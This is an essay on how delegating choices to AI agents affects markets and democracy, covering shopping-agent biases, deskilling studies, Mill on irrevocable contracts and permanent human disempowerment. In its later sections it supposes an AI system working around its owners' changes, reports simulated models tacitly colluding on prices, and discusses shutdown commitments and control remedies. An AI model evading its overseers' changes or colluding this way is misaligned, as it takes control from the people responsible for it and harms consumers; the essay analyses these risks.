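Harari thinks AI may end democracy's advantage over dictatorship in processing information. His Atlantic essay describes both as ways of processing data, with democracy spreading information and decisions among many people and dictatorship concentrating them. He says the Soviet Union lost partly because nobody in the twentieth century could process so much information fast enough in one place. Machine learning works better with more data, so a government that put the records of a billion people into one database could gain an advantage over a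 country that respects privacy.

He is right about part of the problem. Software can now record which boats are half empty and offer the space for sale within seconds. But a database contains only what somebody has recorded, and much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind forms when a person has to choose. A man may not know how much he likes coffee until the price doubles and he has to decide what else to give up. A planner could ask him in advance, but he could answer without giving anything up. If people partly construct their preferences when they choose, a planner can't collect them all beforehand, however fast its computers are.

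### Does a buying agent carry that knowledge?

An AI agent that shops for people can act on what they say they want or on a prediction of it. Suppose a woman needs a winter coat. She walks her dog in the rain, wool makes her itch, and she would pay up to $200, or a bit more for a pocket that fits a tennis ball. If she tells her agent all this, coat makers can learn as much from her purchase as if she had shopped herself, and perhaps more, because she might not have had the patience to look for the pocket. If she only says "buy me a coat", the agent fills in the rest from what similar women bought, and coat makers learn only what the model predicts about her. They might do well for years, but nobody will make the pocket because no coat maker will learn that she wants it.

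In tests, agents have added preferences of their own. Amine Allouah and colleagues (2025) had several models choose products in a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' prices, ratings, labels and positions on the page. The models mostly preferred low prices and high ratings, but they also favoured certain positions on the page, which differed from model to model. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose ones that the shop endorsed. In some categories one model's purchases went largely to a few products, and a seller could gain a substantial share of sales by slightly rewording a description.

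Human shoppers also favour the top of the page, but people who shop through the same model all share its bias. When a popular model is updated, a small firm could lose half its customers overnight, even if none of them has changed their mind. Condorcet's arithmetic applies here too, since ten million buyers who use one agent are more like one very large buyer than ten million independent ones.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a larger simulation, Magentic Marketplace, in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. When the customers' agents could easily find the right businesses, the best models came close to the best possible result for their customers. They did considerably worse when they had more offers to consider. All the models also tended strongly to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick answer 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business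 as a better offer. Engineers may well be able to fix this fault, but a shopper who never sees the rejected offers couldn't tell whether they had.

### Better agents, better prices

Haggling raises another problem because one side's gain is often the other's loss. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models regularly got better deals than others, and some went over budget or accepted unreasonable terms.

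In an experiment called Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude trade real goods for 69 employees. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without further approval. The agents made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, so agents can already run a small second-hand market by themselves. But people whose agents ran on a stronger model got better prices, by a few dollars an item on things that mostly sold for under $20, and those with the weaker model didn't seem to notice.

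That last result is the most troubling, though the sums were tiny and the participants were colleagues at an AI company. Someone who haggles badly at a flea market can see a friend pay less for the same lamp. But if agents negotiate rents, wages and insurance in private, people who can only afford a weak agent may get slightly worse deals on nearly everything, and they would have no bad decision of their own to learn from.

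Agents could also push prices up for everybody. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. If tin were priced this way, a can manufacturer would still use less of it, even though tin wasn't scarce.

Letting machines choose still has benefits. Many people never switch their electricity supplier because comparing tariffs is dull, and suppliers charge them more as a result. An agent that checked tariffs every month would save them money and force suppliers to compete harder. Electricity is the same whoever sells it, so the agent needs to know little about the customer. Savings are likely to be largest in markets like this, where the right choice depends least on what customers themselves know.

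### What survives when people delegate

The outcome depends heavily on who sets the goal. A voter or buyer can tell an AI agent what she wants and let it decide how to get it, or she can also let it work out what she wants.

| Function | The person sets the aim | The agent infers the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing a bad government | Survives, if she says what would count as failure | Depends on the agent noticing, and on its owner having no stake in the result |
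| Pooling many people's judgement | Survives for aims, but weakens on questions of fact if agents share errors | Largely lost if a few models serve everybody |
| Showing politicians what people want | Survives | Politicians learn what the model predicts |
| Finding a good product at a low price | Usually improves | Improves for standard goods such as electricity |
| Telling producers what buyers know | Survives for anything the buyer can put into words | Producers learn what the model favours |
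| Discovering new tastes | Weakens | Mostly lost, unless the agent experiments on purpose |

The table leaves out equal votes because they remain equal only formally. If every citizen has one vote and a third of them vote as one company's agent recommends, each vote still counts equally, but the company has more influence than any newspaper owner ever had. Equality was never a principle of markets, so unequal agents are less of a departure there, although they make existing inequality harder to see.

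Harari's claim fails for dismissing a government, the most robust function on the list. Voters don't need to know much about policy to do it. A citizen can tell her agent to vote against any mayor who takes bribes or lets hospital waiting times double, and a few million instructions like that would frighten most politicians. For this to work, the agent needs accurate news and an owner who isn't allied with the mayor.

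His claim is much stronger where people let the agent infer what they want. If a whole country's agents voted and shopped from predictions based on last year's behaviour, the election would measure public opinion with a delay, which a good survey could do more cheaply. The government would learn nothing from the election that it didn't already have on record, though whether a government chosen that way has the right to rule is a separate question.

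Shops would have a similar problem, and it would take longer to show. A woman who has always disliked olives tries one at a friend's wedding and likes it. Her shopping agent hasn't bought olives in eleven years, and unless she tells it that her taste has changed, the shop will never find out.

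## Whether people could take the decisions back

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that courts should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. His reason doesn't depend on how cruel the master is. Mill thought society should normally leave an adult's voluntary choices alone, because his choosing something is evidence that he wants it or can at least bear it. A servant who is free to quit gives new evidence of this whenever he turns up for work, but a slave doesn't, because he has to be there. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a man be "free not to be free", because a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

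Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He doubted that people should ever be barred from leaving an agreement, except perhaps one about money. He also cited the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wanted contracts for personal services to expire after a limited time. Humboldt's rule would be easy to apply to the student who gives a system standing authority over her education. The authority could lapse every two years unless she renewed it.

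Some political libertarians, who want the state to do very little, reject Mill's exception. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. On this view, a woman's life belongs to her, and an owner may give away what she owns for good. People already make other choices they can't undo, such as having a child. Stopping her from making this one would protect her from herself, which is the kind of interference libertarians object to. Murray Rothbard, also a libertarian, disagreed, arguing in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that nobody can hand over her will, because she will still have it tomorrow, so the contract promises something she can't deliver. That argument works less well for machines, because a system that controls a woman's bank account and signs her contracts doesn't need her continued obedience, as a slave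 owner would.

Mill and Nozick would both let a person hand her decisions to a machine if she could cancel the arrangement later. If she couldn't, Mill would treat the agreement as void, while Nozick would enforce it. But Nozick's argument covers only an adult who gives up her own decisions. A majority that votes to put a machine in charge forever also gives away the decisions of those who voted against it and of children who aren't born yet.

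Few people will ever agree to hand over their decisions irrevocably. More probably, they will accept an arrangement they can cancel and later find that they can't manage without it. In that case too, Mill's evidence that the arrangement suits them is missing, because people may keep a system they can't do without even if it doesn't suit them.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma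 or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by about a fifth, even though the 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

The study was observational, and the second group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can greatly affect the rate. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

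Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The doctors may have been paying less attention. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark might search less carefully when the AI is not there. That habit should be easier to reverse than the loss of a skill.

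*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

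| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. This is encouraging, but the experienced Norwegians got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of those seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

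*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal that doesn't establish how large or lasting the loss is. The review also describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If a hospital let the model make such diagnoses and later gave the job back to its doctors, they would score at least 16 points lower than the model, even if they had forgotten nothing. This is only one trial on written cases, but it shows that taking a decision back can lead to worse decisions simply because the machine is better.

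### Drivers without a phone

Harari's driver follows Google Maps for years and no longer knows his way around his own city. In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 relevant studies. People who used GPS more tended to know their surroundings less well (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). GPS use was not significantly correlated with wayfinding, the ability to plan and follow a route (0.07). So the driver probably knows his city less well, but there is little evidence that he couldn't find his way across it. More than two thirds of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

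People with a poor sense of direction may also use GPS more, which would produce the same correlations. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tried to rule this out. They tested 50 young drivers in Montreal in virtual mazes and retested 13 of them about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in between had declined more on several measures. Dahmani and Bohbot infer that GPS caused the decline, partly because the heavier users hadn't rated their sense of direction any worse. But those ratings didn't predict ability well. In one maze, people who rated themselves highly did no better than others, and in the other they learned faster but did worse on the final test. The follow-up also included too few people to settle the matter.

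When people start using a tool may matter more than how much they use it. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) found that heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests, and suggests that older drivers may have developed their skills before GPS was common. If so, people who learned to decide for themselves before they had AI could take their decisions back fairly easily, while their grandchildren would have to learn from scratch. They could still learn if somebody can teach them. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, years after dropping them, because officers worried about relying entirely on GPS.

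A decline in people's judgement about careers, spouses or candidates would be harder to notice, because no measure like the adenoma detection rate exists for those choices. Mill thought people needed practice at public decisions too. He wanted ordinary people to sit on juries and run local institutions even where officials would do the job better, because this taught them to manage shared affairs. Without such habits, he wrote, "a free constitution can neither be worked nor preserved". A juror who only confirms a program's verdict gets very little of this practice.

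### When the last adviser closes

People may be able to judge human advice but find that nobody offers it any more. Suppose a city has 2,000 school-leavers a year and ten careers advisers with 200 clients each. An adviser needs 150 clients to make a living. A free app arrives, most students prefer it, and the advisers go out of business one by one. Eventually only 120 students a year still want to talk to a person, too few to support an adviser, and the last one quits.

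The other 1,880 students chose only for themselves, but together they removed the option for everyone. Getting it back is harder than losing it was, because at least 150 students would have to return in the same year and somebody would have to train for a profession that has no jobs. The app could therefore become much worse before anybody left it, even though every user could still cancel.

Sweden had a similar problem with cash. As customers moved to cards and phones, banks cut back their cash services, and people who still depended on cash had fewer places to get it. Since 2021 Swedish law has required the largest banks to keep providing these services. A government could protect human advice in the same way, by paying for a few careers advisers, doctors and tax officials who work without AI. This would look wasteful in most years. But without these people, a legal right to have a person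 review an automated decision would be of little use, because no one would still know how to do it.

### When a loss becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the future of civilisation and has no realistic means of getting it back. This could happen while people remained numerous and rich. Handing over decisions isn't enough by itself, however many people do it, because they may still be able to replace the system or change its goals. To keep their influence, people need working institutions through which they can set important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement, but they don't have to supervise everything a machine does.

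The analysis separates how much influence people have now from their chance of avoiding a permanent loss. It writes the first as *H*, between 0 and 1, and the second as *Q*, so that:

probability of permanent loss = 1 − *Q*

Two imaginary countries show why the difference matters. In the first, ministers follow an AI system on almost everything, so *H* is only 0.2. But rival experts check its work, a second supplier could replace it, and last spring officials ran the tax system without it for a week. *Q* might be 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of permanent loss. In the second, ministers often overrule their system, so *H* is 0.7. But one company's software runs the tax office, the police and the electoral register, and the officials who remember the old procedures have retired. If *Q* is 0.6, the chance of permanent loss is 40%, even though people have far more influence today than in the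 first country.

The numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki admit that *H* has no agreed scale. Their definition is sensible but difficult to act on, since nobody can tell that a loss is permanent while it is happening. A government that waited for proof would probably wait too long. It could instead measure how long it takes to get a decision back, by switching a system off for a week every year and recording what goes wrong. The first country has done this, so its officials know how long it takes, while officials in the second have to guess.

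Such a test would miss some obstacles. A country might be able to run its army or its economy without AI but be afraid to give it up while rivals kept using it.

### Firms or machines?

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, thinks power passes to the companies that own the systems. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) describes "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Cummins, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State by Jill Lepore*). According to Shelf Awareness (*The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, 2026), she grants that recent technology has done some good but finds its effects on democratic politics "almost wholly malign". She doesn't think the artificial state is complete, and on a podcast she called the idea that it is inevitable a "bogus premise" (Tech Times UK, *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control*, 2026).

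Lepore's slogans conflict about who rules. Porchlight Books' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) quotes her description of "government without humans", but in an NPR interview with Martin (2026) she spoke of a democracy "ruled by the three richest men on the planet". Her argument supports the second description better, because she blames the choices of particular owners.

Harari has suggested since 2017 that authority could eventually pass from the elite to the algorithms. One way to tell whether this has happened is to look at what follows when an owner wants something changed. Suppose the directors of a careers app want it to recommend more engineering courses. If their staff can make the change within days and it works as intended, the company is in charge. If every attempt produces unexpected results, or the system finds ways around the change, the company has lost at least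 some of its authority. The same is true, though less visibly, if the directors ask the system whether to make the change and always do what it recommends.

For now, Lepore's description seems closer to the truth, since companies decide which models to release, what to train them to refuse and when to replace them. But companies don't choose everything their models do. Probably no one at Google, for example, planned for Gemini to recommend the AfD as often as it did.

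If companies hold the authority, the remedies are political. A state can break up a company, regulate it or take it over, and it can give users the right to move their data to a competitor. Lepore points out that people have dismantled feudalism and slavery. Those examples are encouraging, but lords and slave owners depended on the people they ruled, whereas here people would depend on the companies more than the companies depended on them. Peasants could grow food without a lord, but a country would need another way to run its hospitals before it shut down the only system able to run them.

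Breaking up a company does much less good if people have lost control of its system. The smaller companies would each own a copy of something none of them could direct, and nationalising the original company would give a minister the same problem. The remedies in that case are mostly technical, such as limiting what the system can do without approval and testing whether it stops when told to.

These two fears also lead to opposite demands on the machine. People who fear the owner want a system that refuses some of the owner's orders, such as an order to rig an election, while people who fear the system want one that never refuses. Pettit's objection to unchecked power applies to both the owner and the system, so citizens have reason to want protection from both. They may also need to deal with the companies first, because the easiest way to switch off a system is through a company that still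 controls it.

### What developers have promised

Some developers have made commitments about stopping their models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that the company uses to train its general-access models. Under this document, Claude should generally put safety first during the present phase of AI development, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task if they could finish it only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version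 to guide development from 2027.

A model can accept being shut down without obeying every order, which eases the conflict between the two demands. It could refuse to help its owner rig an election and still let the owner switch it off. It could not then impose its own judgement on anyone, and the owner would have to find other help to rig the election.

These documents state what the companies want, and training may not fully achieve it. They also address the fear of uncontrolled machines more directly than they address Lepore's fear of the machines' owners. The company writes the document, can rewrite it, and has the most direct control over whether the model keeps running. A student who wants the system to stop choosing her courses needs the right to cancel it herself and another source of advice.
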